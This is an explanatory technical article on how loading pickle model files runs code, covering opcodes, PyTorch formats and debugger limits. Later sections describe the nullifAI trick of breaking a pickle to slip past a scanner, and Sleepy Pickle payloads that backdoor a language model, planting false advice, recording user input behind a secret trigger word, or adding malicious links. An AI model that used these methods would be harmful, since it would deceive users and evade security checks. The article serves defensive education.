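# Why pickle model files run code when they are loaded, and why inspecting the loaded model is too late

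## What a pickle model file is and why people still use it

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file. Many machine-learning models are saved in it because PyTorch, the main framework for developing them, uses pickle by default. A pickle file consists of instructions (opcodes) that Python carries out in order to rebuild the saved object, and those instructions can call functions that have nothing to do with the model. Anyone who opens a pickle model file from a stranger is therefore running instructions the stranger wrote, which few people expect when they open a file full of numbers.

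### What goes into a saved model

A model file consists mostly of numbers. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, which the program holds in memory as multidimensional arrays called tensors. The PyTorch tutorial *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018) uses a small image classifier with ten such arrays. The first has the shape 6 × 3 × 5 × 5, or 450 numbers, and all ten contain 62,006 in total. PyTorch collects the arrays in a state dict, a dictionary that maps each array's name to its contents. To get predictions later, a user needs the state dict and the Python code that defines the network's layers.

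Resuming an interrupted training run requires more than the model's parameters. The training script also needs the number of completed passes over the data, and the state and settings of the optimizer, the routine that adjusts the parameters. One such setting is the learning rate (0.001 in the tutorial). Inkawhich saves all of this in one dictionary as a checkpoint, which is often two to three times as large as the model alone. Users can also save the entire model object with a single line of code, without selecting what to include.

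A Python object in memory can hold references to other objects, and those references are no longer valid once the program ends. Serialization converts the object and everything it refers to into a sequence of bytes from which a program can rebuild them later, perhaps on another machine. The Python *pickle* documentation calls Python's version of this process pickling, and the reverse step unpickling, or loading.

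When Python pickles an object that belongs to a class, it saves the object's data and the names of the class and its module, but not the code of the class. It saves functions by name too. The Python developers chose this design so that a programmer can fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved before the fix. The design matters for security because a pickle depends on code already on the loading machine, and Python has to find and import whatever is named in the file.

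### Inside a PyTorch file

Since version 1.6, PyTorch's saving function, `torch.save`, has by default written an uncompressed zip archive with a pickle inside. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes the archive's layout. The entry `data.pkl` holds the pickle, and the folder `data/` holds the raw numbers, with a separate numbered file for each block of memory. Two small entries, `byteorder` and `version`, record the saving machine's byte order and the version of the format it used.

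In a large model, nearly all the bytes are in `data/`, and `data.pkl` is a short description of how to assemble them. It also records which tensors share memory. In one of PyTorch's examples, a user saves the numbers 1 to 9 together with a second tensor that is a view of every other number. The file stores one block of data for both, and if the user doubles the second tensor after loading, the matching entries of the first double too. For tensors on some accelerators, PyTorch puts the numbers in the pickle as well, and then `data/` can be missing.

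The small size of `data.pkl` doesn't make it safe, because the loader has to process it before the raw numbers become a model. PyTorch recommends saving only the state dict, which helps avoid fragile files but does little to protect the recipient. `torch.save` writes a state dict as a pickle too, and nobody can tell from the outside whether a given `data.pkl` describes only a dictionary of arrays.

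### Why the extension does not settle the format

A file's name only hints at whether it is a pickle file. PyTorch describes `.pt` and `.pth` as conventions, so users can choose another extension, and other libraries add their own. *Model persistence*, a guide from the developers of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, lists joblib and cloudpickle alongside pickle as ways to save a model, and both use pickle underneath.

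| Extension | Usual origin | What the file may turn out to be |
|---|---|---|
| .pt, .pth | `torch.save` | a zip archive with a pickle inside, or PyTorch's older format |
| .bin | PyTorch models on sharing sites | the same, though unrelated programs use .bin for any binary data |
| .tar | `torch.save`, for checkpoints with several parts | a zip archive in spite of its name, or a real tar archive |
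| .pkl, .pickle | Python's pickle module | a bare pickle, or a PyTorch file |
| .joblib | joblib, which handles large arrays efficiently | a pickle, sometimes compressed |
| .npy, .npz | NumPy, Python's standard array library | plain numbers, or pickled objects |
| .pt2 | `torch.export` | an exported program, which has its own loading function |

A model file's extension can wrongly suggest that it uses pickle, though how often this happens is only partly known. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 10,125 model files with any of 13 extensions that suggested they might use pickle. The hosting site had already published pickle scans for 8,859 of them. The researchers checked the other 1,266 and found that 685 needed pickle and 580 did not; they could not access the remaining file. They also point out that a tool that relies on extensions can miss a pickle with an unusual one,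 such as `.model`.

### Why pickle was convenient

For years, the software engineer Nelson Elhage saw practically no valid use for pickle and put its popularity down to carelessness, but changed position somewhat after taking up machine-learning work. *What's with ML software and pickles?* (Made of Bugs, 2023) begins its explanation of that popularity with the researchers' goal, which is to produce knowledge. Most of their code is short-lived, and usually only the people who write it run it.

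Elhage imagines a researcher with a new network design. She has to send a description of it to a computing cluster, save snapshots in case the hardware fails, and reload the finished models for experiments. If she designed a file format for her settings and wrote code to translate in both directions, every new idea would mean changing the format, the translation code and the model. With pickle she can save the model object directly, including its custom parts, without a schema that specifies in advance what fields a file may contain. Refactoring her code may make last month's files unreadable, but she has probably lost interest in most of them.

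That is a good argument for a file that never leaves the team. Elhage complains that the habit spread beyond teams and into the tools. PyTorch's own format uses pickle, although most model files need only lists and dictionaries of strings and tensors. A PyTorch developer explained why in an early forum thread, *Is new serialization format documented?*. The developers of the older Torch framework, for the language Lua, had written their serialization from scratch. PyTorch's developers relied on pickle because it was robust and conformed to Python's standards, though it gave them less control over the format.

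Even in a 2021 article about pickle's dangers, *Never a dill moment*, the security company Trail of Bits acknowledged that pickle is easy to use, needs no extra software and handles custom objects. Among other limits, pickle cannot save unnamed functions, but the cloudpickle library can. Inkawhich also warns that a model saved whole is tied to the exact classes and directory structure of the project that produced it, so it can break when someone reorganises the code.

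Speed is another reason some developers still use pickle. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) reports timings for 11 models in pickle and in safetensors, a format designed to replace pickle by Hugging Face, the company behind the largest public site for sharing models. Pickle wrote checkpoints of about 1 GiB or more 1.26 to 1.51 times faster, saving at most 7.84 seconds, on the largest checkpoint, an 18 GiB Llama language model. Safetensors read all 11 models 1.24 to 1.87 times faster. Faster writing may matter to a team that saves checkpoints constantly and seldom loads them, but someone who downloads a model only reads it, so for them pickle is slower as well as riskier.

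### The comparison with JSON

JSON, a text format used for much of the data exchanged on the web, does a similar job to pickle but is much more restricted. People can read JSON, and programs in many languages can parse it, while a pickle is binary and specific to Python. By default, JSON can represent only some of Python's built-in types and no custom classes, while pickle can represent a very wide range of both. Loading JSON from an untrusted source does not in itself let that source run code.

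Pickle has to restore objects of classes that its designers didn't know about, so it lets a file name a class or function for Python to import and call with arguments from the file. The same mechanism that rebuilds an unusual network layer can also call a function that deletes files. JSON has no syntax for a function call, so a JSON parser given `{"lr": 0.001, "momentum": 0.9}` just builds a dictionary with two numbers in it.

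The developers therefore warn near the top of the documentation: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust." They also rule out data that someone could have tampered with, so an honest author is not enough if the file passed through other hands. They suggest JSON as a safer option for untrusted data. JSON works well for a model's settings but is clumsy for its parameters, because a number that occupies four bytes in memory can take ten or more characters as text. Trail of Bits nevertheless considered it sufficient for a state dict. Safetensors avoids the problem by putting a short JSON header in front of raw numerical data, as PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains.

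### How common pickle models are

The most detailed count comes from Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*. They measured Hugging Face at ten points over about two years, each time looking at the repositories (project pages with their files) that had at least 1,000 downloads a month. They used two existing datasets for 2023 and added their own measurements in August 2024, November 2024 and March 2025. The number of these repositories rose from 2,296 to 16,661. Even the larger figure is under one per cent of the models on the site, but these are the most downloaded ones.

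In March 2025, 44.9% of the repositories contained pickle models, and 21% contained only pickle models. Users downloaded the pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only as pickles. Over 500 of the pickle-only models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel, so users who download only from well-known companies can still encounter the format.

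*PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites the same research for a larger figure, a rise from 500 million to 2.1 billion monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models. About 1.7 billion of those 2.1 billion downloads were from repositories that also offer a safetensors version, and the download counts don't show which version users loaded. Some of the rise must also reflect the sevenfold growth in the number of repositories counted. The remaining 400 million better indicates how often people had no alternative in the same repository.

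Qin and colleagues more recently found a much lower share. Of 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle models. The two percentages describe different populations, because the newer study leaves out everything published before July 2025, including old models that people still download. Differences in counting explain little of the gap. Kellas and colleagues went by file extension alone, which they call a proxy, and Qin and colleagues used a list that includes all the same pickle extensions and several more. Qin and colleagues did not count 580 files that turned out not to need pickle, but including them would raise the newer share only to about 15%, even if each were in a separate repository.

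It seems that most people who publish a popular model now choose another format, while older pickle models remain in use. But some well-known companies still publish new pickle models. The most popular pickle model among the new repositories came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month, and NVIDIA and IBM published others.

### Two claims to examine

The decision about how to open a pickle model file depends on two consequences of the way pickle works.

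Loading a pickle model file executes instructions in the file, which can make Python import and run arbitrary functions. *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch's announcement of a safer default for its loading function, `torch.load`, calls ordinary pickle loading inherently unsafe for this reason. scikit-learn's developers compare loading an untrusted pickle to executing untrusted code. Since version 2.6, `torch.load` has by default refused functions outside a short list, which reduces the danger for PyTorch files but does not remove it. Python's own `pickle.load` has no such default.

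In the line `model = pickle.load(f)`, Python carries out the file's instructions before it assigns a value to `model`. A user who then prints the model, checks its type or opens it in a debugger is inspecting the result of instructions that have already run.

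## How loading a pickle runs code, one instruction at a time

Calling `pickle.load` starts a small interpreter inside Python, the pickle machine, which executes the file's opcodes in order. Current versions of Python support 68 pickle opcodes. Most of them only build numbers, strings and lists, and a file that contains nothing else cannot call a function. The few that import modules and call functions are there to restore more complicated objects, but a single call is enough for an attacker.

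### The pickle machine

The machine holds objects in two places, the stack and the memo. Most opcodes put an object on top of the stack or take objects off it. The memo is a numbered store of objects the machine has already built, which later opcodes can fetch. It allows the same object to appear in several places. If a list contains one tensor twice, the loader has to build a single tensor and refer to it twice.

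Trail of Bits traced the loading of a harmless list, `[1, '2', {3: 4}]`, which takes 15 opcodes. The first two, PROTO and FRAME, give the format version and the length of the block that follows. EMPTY_LIST puts an empty list on the stack, and MARK puts a marker above it. The next opcodes push the number 1, the string '2', an empty dictionary, and the numbers 3 and 4. SETITEM then moves 3 and 4 into the dictionary as a key and its value, and APPENDS moves everything above the marker into the list. STOP takes the finished list off the stack, and `pickle.load` returns it. Three MEMOIZE opcodes also store the list, the string and the dictionary in the memo, although nothing in this file fetches them again.

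The source code of Python's pickle module includes a readable version of the machine, and the loop that drives it is only a few lines long. Simplified, it amounts to this:

```python
while True:
    opcode = read(1)      # take the next byte of the file
    actions[opcode]()     # carry it out now
```

Some actions read more bytes, such as the digits of a number, before the loop repeats. Python normally uses a faster version written in C, which runs the same opcodes in the same order.

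Python does not validate the whole file before it enters this loop. The machine checks for errors only as it reaches each opcode. It rejects a protocol number (the format version) above 5, a negative length, or a byte that matches no opcode. FRAME makes it read a block ahead, typically up to about 64 KiB, but it then checks only that the block is complete. These checks cover whether the file is well formed, not what a function will do when the machine calls it.

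A function call near the start of a file therefore runs before the machine has read the rest. If the file is damaged further on, the load ends with an error, but the call has already happened, so an error message doesn't mean that nothing ran. Trail of Bits also point out that pickle is a streaming format, so a program that loads a bare pickle straight from a network connection can run the first opcodes while later ones are still arriving. PyTorch's zip archives differ slightly, because the index of a zip file is at its end and the program needs the complete archive to find `data.pkl`. It then runs the opcodes in that entry one by one, as in any other pickle.

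### The documentation's example, opcode by opcode

Python's documentation includes a short pickle that its developers typed by hand, without saving any object:

```python
data = b"cos\nsystem\n(S'echo hello world'\ntR."
pickle.loads(data)
```

`pickle.loads` works like `pickle.load`, but reads bytes that are already in memory. The 35 bytes use protocol 0, the oldest version of the format, in which every opcode is a printable character. `\n` stands for a line break. The bytes contain a reference to `os.system`, a standard Python function that passes a string to the operating system's command shell. Here the command is `echo`, which prints the words after it.

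| Bytes | Opcode | Action | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cos\nsystem\n` | GLOBAL | imports the module `os` and looks up `system` in it | `os.system` |
| `(` | MARK | puts down a marker | `os.system`, marker |
| `S'echo hello world'\n` | STRING | adds a string | `os.system`, marker, `'echo hello world'` |
| `t` | TUPLE | gathers everything above the marker into a tuple and removes the marker | `os.system`, `('echo hello world',)` |
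| `R` | REDUCE | calls `os.system` with the contents of the tuple, so **the command runs here** | `0` |
| `.` | STOP | takes the top object off and returns it to the caller | empty |

A tuple is a fixed sequence of values. This one holds the only argument for the call.

Up to and including TUPLE, no command has run. `os.system` is on the stack, but only as an object that Python has looked up, much as a phone number on a piece of paper is not yet a call. REDUCE makes the call, and in the readable version of the machine its action consists of three lines:

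```python
args = stack.pop()
func = stack[-1]
stack[-1] = func(*args)
```

The first line takes the tuple off the stack. The second finds the object underneath, and the third calls that object and puts the result in its place. None of these lines checks what `func` is or where it came from.

In an interactive session, the user sees `hello world` and then `0`. The shell printed `hello world` during REDUCE. The `0` is the value that `pickle.loads` returned, which here is the exit status from `os.system` and means that the command succeeded. If the user had written `model = pickle.loads(data)`, `model` would contain the integer 0. An integer has no record of the function that produced it, so inspecting `model` would not reveal the call to `os.system` or the command.

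The POP opcode discards the top of the stack, so a file can make a call, throw the result away and go on to build an ordinary model. The user then receives that model rather than a zero, which would at least raise suspicion. Python itself writes REDUCE followed by POP in one documented case, when a programmer supplies a custom function for restoring an object's state and Python doesn't need its return value. Trail of Bits inserted a call that prints "Hello World!" into the pickle of the small list. Loading it printed the greeting and still returned `[1, '2', {3: 4}]`.

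### Which opcodes can run code

Kellas and colleagues sort the opcodes that deal with callables into four groups: those that import a callable, those that create an instance of a class, those that call a function, and one that finishes an object by restoring its state. The table roughly follows this division but lists two old opcodes separately because they can do more than their descriptions suggest.

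| Opcodes | Action during the load | Code that can run |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL, STACK_GLOBAL | import a module and put something from it on the stack | the module's top-level code |
| REDUCE | calls a callable with arguments from the stack | the callable |
| NEWOBJ, NEWOBJ_EX | create an instance without the usual set-up | the class's `__new__` method |
| INST, OBJ | create an instance, or call whatever is there | the class or function |
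| BUILD | restores an object's saved state | the object's `__setstate__` method |

The GLOBAL instruction imports a function or class, using the module and object names written directly after it. STACK_GLOBAL, added in protocol 4, takes both names from the stack, so they may appear much earlier in the file and be retrieved through the memo. For both instructions, Python passes the names to the `find_class` method, which finds functions as well as classes. A program can override this method to refuse some names. By default, it imports any module it can find and returns whatever the module has under the given name.

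The first time a process imports a module, Python runs the module's top-level code, meaning the lines that are not inside a function. Suppose a file `helper.py` has `print("helper loaded")` at its top level. A GLOBAL opcode that names anything in `helper` then prints that text, even if no REDUCE follows. Trail of Bits considers GLOBAL dangerous on its own for this reason. The danger is narrower than with REDUCE, because the module must already be on the machine and its top-level code runs only once per process. Python has already imported `os` when it starts, so in the worked example GLOBAL only looks up a function. However, Python usually searches the running script's folder for modules, and that folder may contain a Python file downloaded along with a model.

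REDUCE calls a function and leaves the result on the stack, where later opcodes can use it. The result can be an argument to the next call or, if it is callable, the next REDUCE can call it. A pickle can chain any number of calls this way.

Modern pickles usually create an object of a custom class with the NEWOBJ opcode. It calls the class's `__new__` method but skips `__init__`, the method that normally sets up a new object. NEWOBJ_EX does the same with named arguments. Most classes inherit a `__new__` that only creates an empty object, so these two opcodes do little by themselves.

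INST and OBJ date from protocols 0 and 1. Both can call functions, although Python's developers describe them as ways of building a class instance. If there are arguments on the stack, or if the object is not a class, the machine calls the object, and calling a class also runs its `__init__`. INST combines the import and the call in one opcode. A person who reads through a pickle looking only for REDUCE could therefore miss a function call. Pickles can still use both opcodes because, according to the opcode reference in Python's source code, opcodes never go away, so that old pickles stay readable forever.

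The BUILD instruction restores an object's state, which is usually a dictionary of its attributes, by copying it into the new object. If the class defines a `__setstate__` method, BUILD calls that method with the state instead. Python's documentation gives a benign example, the class `TextReader`, which reads a text file and numbers its lines. Pickle cannot save an open file, so the class saves only the file's name and the number of lines read. On loading, its `__setstate__` reopens the named file and skips to where the reader left off. Loading this object therefore opens a file on the loading machine, and the name of that file comes from the pickle.

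Another five opcodes depend on what the loading program has prepared. EXT1, EXT2 and EXT4 look up a function or class by number in a registry that the program must have filled. PERSID and BINPERSID pass an identifier to the loader's `persistent_load` method, and cause an error if the program has not supplied one. PyTorch supplies one and uses it to fetch the blocks of raw numbers from the `data/` folder of its archive.

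All the other opcodes build data or manage the machine. They create numbers, strings, bytes, True, False, None, lists, tuples, dictionaries and sets, or they place markers, use the memo, and discard or duplicate the top of the stack. Opcodes that fill containers, such as APPENDS and SETITEMS, use the methods of whatever object is on the stack to be filled. This is harmless with an ordinary list or dictionary, but if an earlier opcode has put an instance of some other class there, that class's version of the method runs. Dictionaries and sets also call a method of each key or element to determine where to store it.

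A pickle file must look up a function or a foreign object before it can put one on the stack. REDUCE fails if the stack holds only numbers and strings, because none of them is callable. Nearly every way of running code from a pickle therefore starts with an import opcode, which calls `find_class`. The main exception is `persistent_load`, whose behaviour the loading program determines.

### What `__reduce__` does, and when

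Programmers seldom write opcodes by hand. When Python saves an object whose type has no dedicated opcodes, it looks up how to rebuild the object, which a class can specify by defining a method called `__reduce__`. The method normally returns a callable and a tuple of arguments. Python writes both into the pickle, followed by REDUCE, the opcode named after the method.

People often describe `__reduce__` as the method that runs when someone loads the file. In fact it runs when someone saves the object. The function that it returned is what runs at load, as two plain print calls make visible:

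```python
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        print("saving")
        return print, ("loading",)

data = pickle.dumps(Greeting())   # prints: saving
result = pickle.loads(data)       # prints: loading
```

To turn the object into bytes, `pickle.dumps` calls `__reduce__`, which prints "saving" and returns the built-in function `print` and its one argument, the string "loading". The pickle records the function's name (`print` in the module `builtins`), the string and a REDUCE opcode. `pickle.loads` then finds `print`, calls it with that string, and returns the result. Since `print` returns None, `result` is None rather than a `Greeting` object.

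The bytes in `data` contain neither the word "saving" nor the name `Greeting`. Someone who loads them on a machine without that class will still see "loading". A recipient who searches the model's published source code for a suspicious `__reduce__` method may therefore find nothing, because the author can send the pickle without the class that produced it.

The returned tuple can have up to six items, which determine the opcodes pickle writes. The first two, the callable and its arguments, are required and produce a REDUCE. The third is the object's state, which BUILD restores. The fourth supplies elements for objects that behave like lists, and the fifth does so for objects that behave like dictionaries. The sixth is a custom function for restoring state, whose result Python discards with POP. A class may also define `__reduce_ex__`, which does the same job but receives the protocol number.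 Python prefers it when both exist.

When Python saves an object, it checks that the first of these values is callable and the second is a tuple. It also checks that a function's recorded name leads back to the same function. These checks help an honest programmer find mistakes, but they don't protect the recipient, because they run on the author's machine and the author can skip Python's saving code and type the bytes directly, as the developers did for the documentation's example.

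### An honest use: rebuilding a tensor

Saved models rely on this feature throughout. PyTorch's tensor class defines `__reduce_ex__`, and for an ordinary tensor the pickle names the function `_rebuild_tensor_v2`. PyTorch's *Source code for torch._utils* shows that this function creates an empty tensor with the right type of number on the right device, then attaches a block of stored numbers to it, with a starting position, a size and a stride. The stride is the number of places to move along the block for one step in each dimension.

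For the first array in Inkawhich's image classifier, the starting position is 0, the size is (6, 3, 5, 5) and the stride is (75, 25, 5, 1). The first stride value is 75 because moving one step along the first dimension skips 3 × 5 × 5 numbers. Two more arguments are a flag for whether PyTorch should track the tensor for training and a dictionary of hooks, which are functions that PyTorch calls during training. The dictionary is now normally empty. Loading the classifier's state dict calls `_rebuild_tensor_v2` ten times, once for each array.

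| | Rebuilding a tensor | The documentation's example |
|---|---|---|
| Callable named in the file | `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2` | `os.system` |
| Arguments | a block of numbers, position, size, stride and two settings | `'echo hello world'` |
| Opcode that makes the call | REDUCE | REDUCE |
| Result left on the stack | a tensor | 0 |
| Other effects | none | the shell runs a command |

The pickle machine processes both columns the same way. It finds a callable by name, calls it with a tuple of arguments and keeps the result. Telling a legitimate call from a harmful one requires information about what the named function does, which the machine doesn't have.

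Legitimate calls can have side effects too. Kellas and colleagues illustrate this feature with a small imaginary library in which a tensor's `__reduce__` returns a function that reads a weights file, along with the file's name. Loading such a model legitimately opens a file. A loader that rejected every REDUCE instruction would reject practically all PyTorch models along with the malicious files, because Python uses REDUCE even for some built-in types. In protocols before 4, for example, Python saves a set as a call to `set` with a list of the elements, and `torch.save` uses protocol 2 by default.

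The tensor example also shows that a pickle depends on names. In the forum thread *Question about '_rebuild_tensor_v2'*, a user wanted to load a model in an older version of PyTorch than the one used to train it. The older version had no function called `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, so the user defined one with that name in the script before loading the model. Loading the model then called this substitute, because the pickle contained only the function's name and Python used whatever that name referred to at the time. PyTorch used to save hooks with tensors, and a model saved with a hook would no longer load if someone renamed the hook function. This was one of the developers' reasons for no longer saving hooks.

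### Why the lack of loops protects nobody

Pickle is a very weak programming language. Python's developers note in the opcode reference that the machine that runs it has no loops, conditional tests, or arithmetic. It carries out each opcode once. Trail of Bits adds that the machine keeps its instructions separate from the memory it writes to, so a pickle cannot rewrite itself while it runs. Even with these limits, loading a pickle can run harmful code.

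These limits apply only to the opcodes. The functions that REDUCE calls run outside the pickle machine, in ordinary Python, which has loops and conditions. `os.system` passes its text to a command shell, which also has them. The developers' list of missing features includes function calls, which is true only in the sense that a pickle cannot define functions, though it can call existing Python ones.

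Some of those functions accept a program as their argument. `eval` evaluates any Python expression given as text, and the documentation has a second hand-typed pickle that uses `eval` to run the same `echo` command. `exec` runs whole programs given as text. Six opcodes are enough in each case, because the pickle machine treats the program as an ordinary string and the called function runs it. An attack can therefore grow longer and more complex without needing more opcodes, so a pickle with few opcodes is no safer than one with many.

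Python stores functions in a pickle by name, without their code. This hardly restricts an attacker, because the recipient's machine already has the code. Every standard Python installation includes functions that delete files or start other programs, because ordinary software needs them. The author of a pickle names one of these functions and supplies its arguments. Machine-learning environments tend to have many extra packages installed, and each adds more functions to choose from.

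A function called this way has the same permissions as the program that loaded the file. If that program can read a user's documents or send data over the network, so can the function. On a server that trains models, those permissions may include access to private datasets and the keys for other systems.

### Why this is a design feature and not a bug

Python's developers knew about the danger early on. The Python 2.2 manual's section *3.14.6 Security* treats saving as safe because the programmer controls the objects involved, but advises against loading a string from a dubious source, since that could create unexpected objects and run their methods. In November 2001, several developers discussed the problem in a Python bug report, *Security review of pickle/marshal docs*. One of them, Barry Warsaw, worried that the default class in the standard module for handling web cookies made it easy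 to write a server that visitors could attack through the cookies they sent. He also pointed out that Python had no safe built-in way to load data from untrusted sources.

Python 2.2 had a safety check that stopped the loader from calling certain functions and constructors unless a programmer had marked them as safe or entered them in a global registry. The comments in the opcode reference show that the check was inconsistent. REDUCE checked functions but allowed any class. INST tested only whether the mark existed, so it accepted even a class explicitly marked as unsafe, and OBJ did not check at all.

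The developers removed the check instead of repairing it. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, and Tim Peters, another of its main developers, explained why in a design document, *PEP 307* (2003). They argued that the check gave people a false sense of security. Nobody had audited the code to prove that an untrusted pickle couldn't call unwanted functions, and known bugs made the protection easy to get around. They thought people were better off knowing that a protocol is insecure than trusting one that nobody has checked thoroughly. They noted that even high-quality implementations of widely used protocols regularly turn out to have flaws, and that pickle would need far more work before anyone could promise that it was secure. From Python 2.3 on, a warning replaced the check.

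There is a good argument for that decision besides the shortage of time. Pickle has to handle classes that its developers have never seen, so a general list of permitted functions would either exclude many legitimate objects or be too long for anyone to vouch for. PyTorch could adopt its restricted default because a state dict needs only a few known functions.

The argument's weakness is that it relies on people knowing about the warning. In 2003 the typical pickle user was a programmer who called `pickle.load` directly and could be expected to read the manual. Today, many people who open a model file never call that function themselves, because a library does it for them. The decision still stands, however. The current code for REDUCE does not check the callable, and upgrading to the newest version of Python does not make it any safer to pass an untrusted file to `pickle.load`.

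## Why a debugger or IDE sees the model too late

A debugger pauses a program so that a programmer can examine its variables. An IDE (integrated development environment), such as Spyder or VS Code, combines a debugger with an editor and often adds a pane that lists the variables. Checking a stranger's model in either tool is too late, because the model becomes a variable only after the load has finished, and by then Python has already called whatever functions the file specified.

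### The order of events

A script usually loads a pickle model in two lines:

```python
with open("model.pkl", "rb") as f:
    model = pickle.load(f)
```

| Step | What Python does | What a person can examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | opens the file | the file's bytes |
| 2 | **carries out the opcodes**, including any imports and calls | no model yet |
| 3 | reaches STOP, and `pickle.load` returns an object | no variable yet |
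| 4 | assigns the object to `model` | the finished object |
| 5 | moves to the next line | the finished object, in a debugger, variable pane, notebook cell or type check |

A payload runs in step 2. Python always evaluates the right-hand side of an assignment before naming the result, so rearranging the script doesn't make `model` exist any earlier. In a notebook, Python finishes the cell that loads the file before it starts the cell that displays the model. Variable panes can list only objects that already exist. For example, Real Python's *Spyder*, an introduction to that IDE, describes its Variable Explorer as showing variables in the current state of execution.

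If the load fails during step 2, Python doesn't assign a new value to `model`. In a notebook where an earlier cell already created `model`, the variable keeps its old value, and the pane misleadingly continues to show a normal-looking model that didn't come from the new file.

### Breakpoints and stepping

A breakpoint pauses the program just before a particular line. If the breakpoint is on the line after the load, the program pauses at step 5. If it is on the load line, the program pauses before any opcodes run, and the user can still stop it. But at that point `f` is only an open file, so the debugger has no model to show.

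Typing `pickle.load(f)` at the debugger's prompt to preview a file performs a real load, with all the program's permissions. According to the Python documentation, pdb, the standard debugger, executes such statements in the context of the program being debugged. Many IDEs also let the user enter a watch expression, which the debugger evaluates again whenever the program pauses, so a load entered there can run several times.

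Stepping over the load line makes the debugger run the whole line and pause on the next one, which is again step 5.

Stepping into the line doesn't let the debugger follow what happens inside `pickle.load`, because it can only pause on lines of Python and the normal loader is compiled C. According to gopy's *Modules/_pickle.c*, a guide to the source code of Python 3.14, the C file contains the complete loading machinery, including the code for REDUCE. If the pickle calls a function written in Python, the debugger may pause at that function's first line, unless its settings skip library code. It can't do this for `os.system`, which is also compiled, so in the documentation's example the greeting appears before the debugger pauses again.

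Post-mortem debugging starts even later, after the program has crashed. If the program was running under pdb from the command line, pdb opens a session where the user can examine the variables as they were at the time of the error. The Python documentation's *pdb* page explains that pdb restarts the program after this session and keeps its breakpoints. If the user then continues, the program loads the model and runs any payload again. Pdb can also attach to a program that is already running, but a server has usually loaded its model long before anyone attaches a debugger.

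### Why an error message is no reassurance

Programmers often put a `try` and `except` around an operation that might fail:

```python
try:
    model = pickle.load(f)
except Exception:
    print("could not load the model")
```

Catching exceptions is good practice with damaged files. Python's developers list several that a load can raise, including `UnpicklingError`, `ImportError` and `EOFError` (the data ended too soon). But catching an exception does not undo calls that the file triggered before the error.

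In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that exploited this, and named the technique nullifAI. Each pickle began with a payload and broke off shortly afterwards, leaving the rest of the object incomplete. The payload was a reverse shell, a program that connects from the victim's machine to the attacker's and accepts commands. It adapted to the victim's operating system and connected to a fixed internet address.

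To test what happens when someone loads a broken file, ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle that creates a small text file, and a copy with a fault just before the end. Loading either one created the text file, even though Python reported an error for the faulty copy. Picklescan, Hugging Face's scanner at the time, warned about the valid version. With the faulty copy, it stopped at the error and did not report the dangerous function, because it checked that a file was valid before it looked for threats.

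The test is better evidence of the danger than the two models, which ReversingLabs thought looked more like a proof of concept than a campaign against real users. The attackers had packed the models in an archive format that `torch.load` does not open, so a user who passed the download directly to `torch.load` would not have started the reverse shell. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to recognise threats in broken files.

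The finding matters most when a downloaded file fails to load, because the user is likely to try another version of Python, then another computer, and then ask a colleague to try. If the payload is at the start of the file, each attempt runs it again.

### Why the loaded model can look normal

After a load succeeds, a script may check the type of the result, for instance with `isinstance(model, dict)`. The check can catch mistakes, and an unexpected result, such as the integer 0 from the documentation's example, is a good reason for suspicion. Passing it is little evidence that the file is safe, because a pickle can call a function, discard the result and then build a genuine state dict.

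Inspecting an object can run further code. Python prints an object by calling its `__repr__` method, and reading an attribute can call `__getattr__`. A variable pane may do both automatically. These methods are harmless for ordinary dictionaries and tensors, but a payload may have replaced them.

Payloads can also change the model itself. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* introduced this attack in 2024 under the name Sleepy Pickle. An attacker rarely knows what kind of machine will load a malicious pickle, and firewalls and limited permissions may keep the payload away from private files. But the model is always there, so Sleepy Pickle alters it during the load by changing some of its parameters or replacing its methods.

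The researchers built three demonstrations. The first changed a small part of the weights of GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI language model, using a modified version of a technique for editing single facts in a model. The altered model treated drinking bleach as a cure for flu but kept its other knowledge. This kind of change can add less than 0.1% to the file's size. The payload checked the computer's time zone to determine whether to alter the model.

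The other two demonstrations replaced the function that produces the model's answers. In one, the new function recorded what users typed and printed it all when someone entered a secret word. This let the attacker retrieve private data through the application's normal interface, without a network connection for a firewall to block. In the other, the new function added malicious links to summaries of web pages.

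Trail of Bits say that comparing a stored model file with a reference copy does not reveal such changes, because they happen only when Python loads the model. This is true of the weights, but comparing the entire file with a clean original would show the added payload.

Comparing the weights after loading works better against the first demonstration. A user who compares every number with a trustworthy copy will find the altered ones. A few spot checks could easily miss them. A payload that depends on the time zone might also leave the model unchanged on a test machine in London but alter it on a server in Singapore. Even a complete comparison does not detect replaced methods, which leave the numbers unchanged, or a payload that copied the user's passwords and never touched the model.

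The comparison also runs inside a process that the payload may have changed. Code can replace functions in a running Python program, including the function that compares two tensors. A fresh process avoids this problem only if it doesn't load the suspicious file again. A user who already has trustworthy weights for the same model can use those instead.

Trail of Bits notes that a pickle with no model in it can corrupt other models if a program loads them together. For example, a file of preprocessing settings could corrupt a model while the user carefully examines that model.

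### Inspection tools that load the file

Several tools that seem to let you look inside a pickle file load it first. For example, Python's built-in command `python -m pickle model.pkl` displays a file's contents by executing its opcodes. For files from untrusted sources, Python's developers recommend `python -m pickletools`, which lists the opcodes without executing them.

Data analysts have a similar function, `pandas.read_pickle`, in pandas, a widely used Python library for working with tables. It is named like the functions that read spreadsheets and text files, and pandas' developers warn that using it on untrusted data can be unsafe. It loads any pickled object, not just tables. It also accepts a web address, so a single line of code can download a pickle and run it.

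Other programs call `pandas.read_pickle` on the user's behalf. ydata-profiling, for example, summarises datasets, so it is an obvious choice for someone who has just received an unfamiliar file. HiddenLayer's security advisory *Pickle Load in Read Pandas Utility Function* (2024) describes a helper function in versions 3.7.0 and newer that chooses how to read a file by its extension and passes anything ending in `.pkl` or `.pickle` to `pandas.read_pickle`. The tool's command-line version uses this helper by default.

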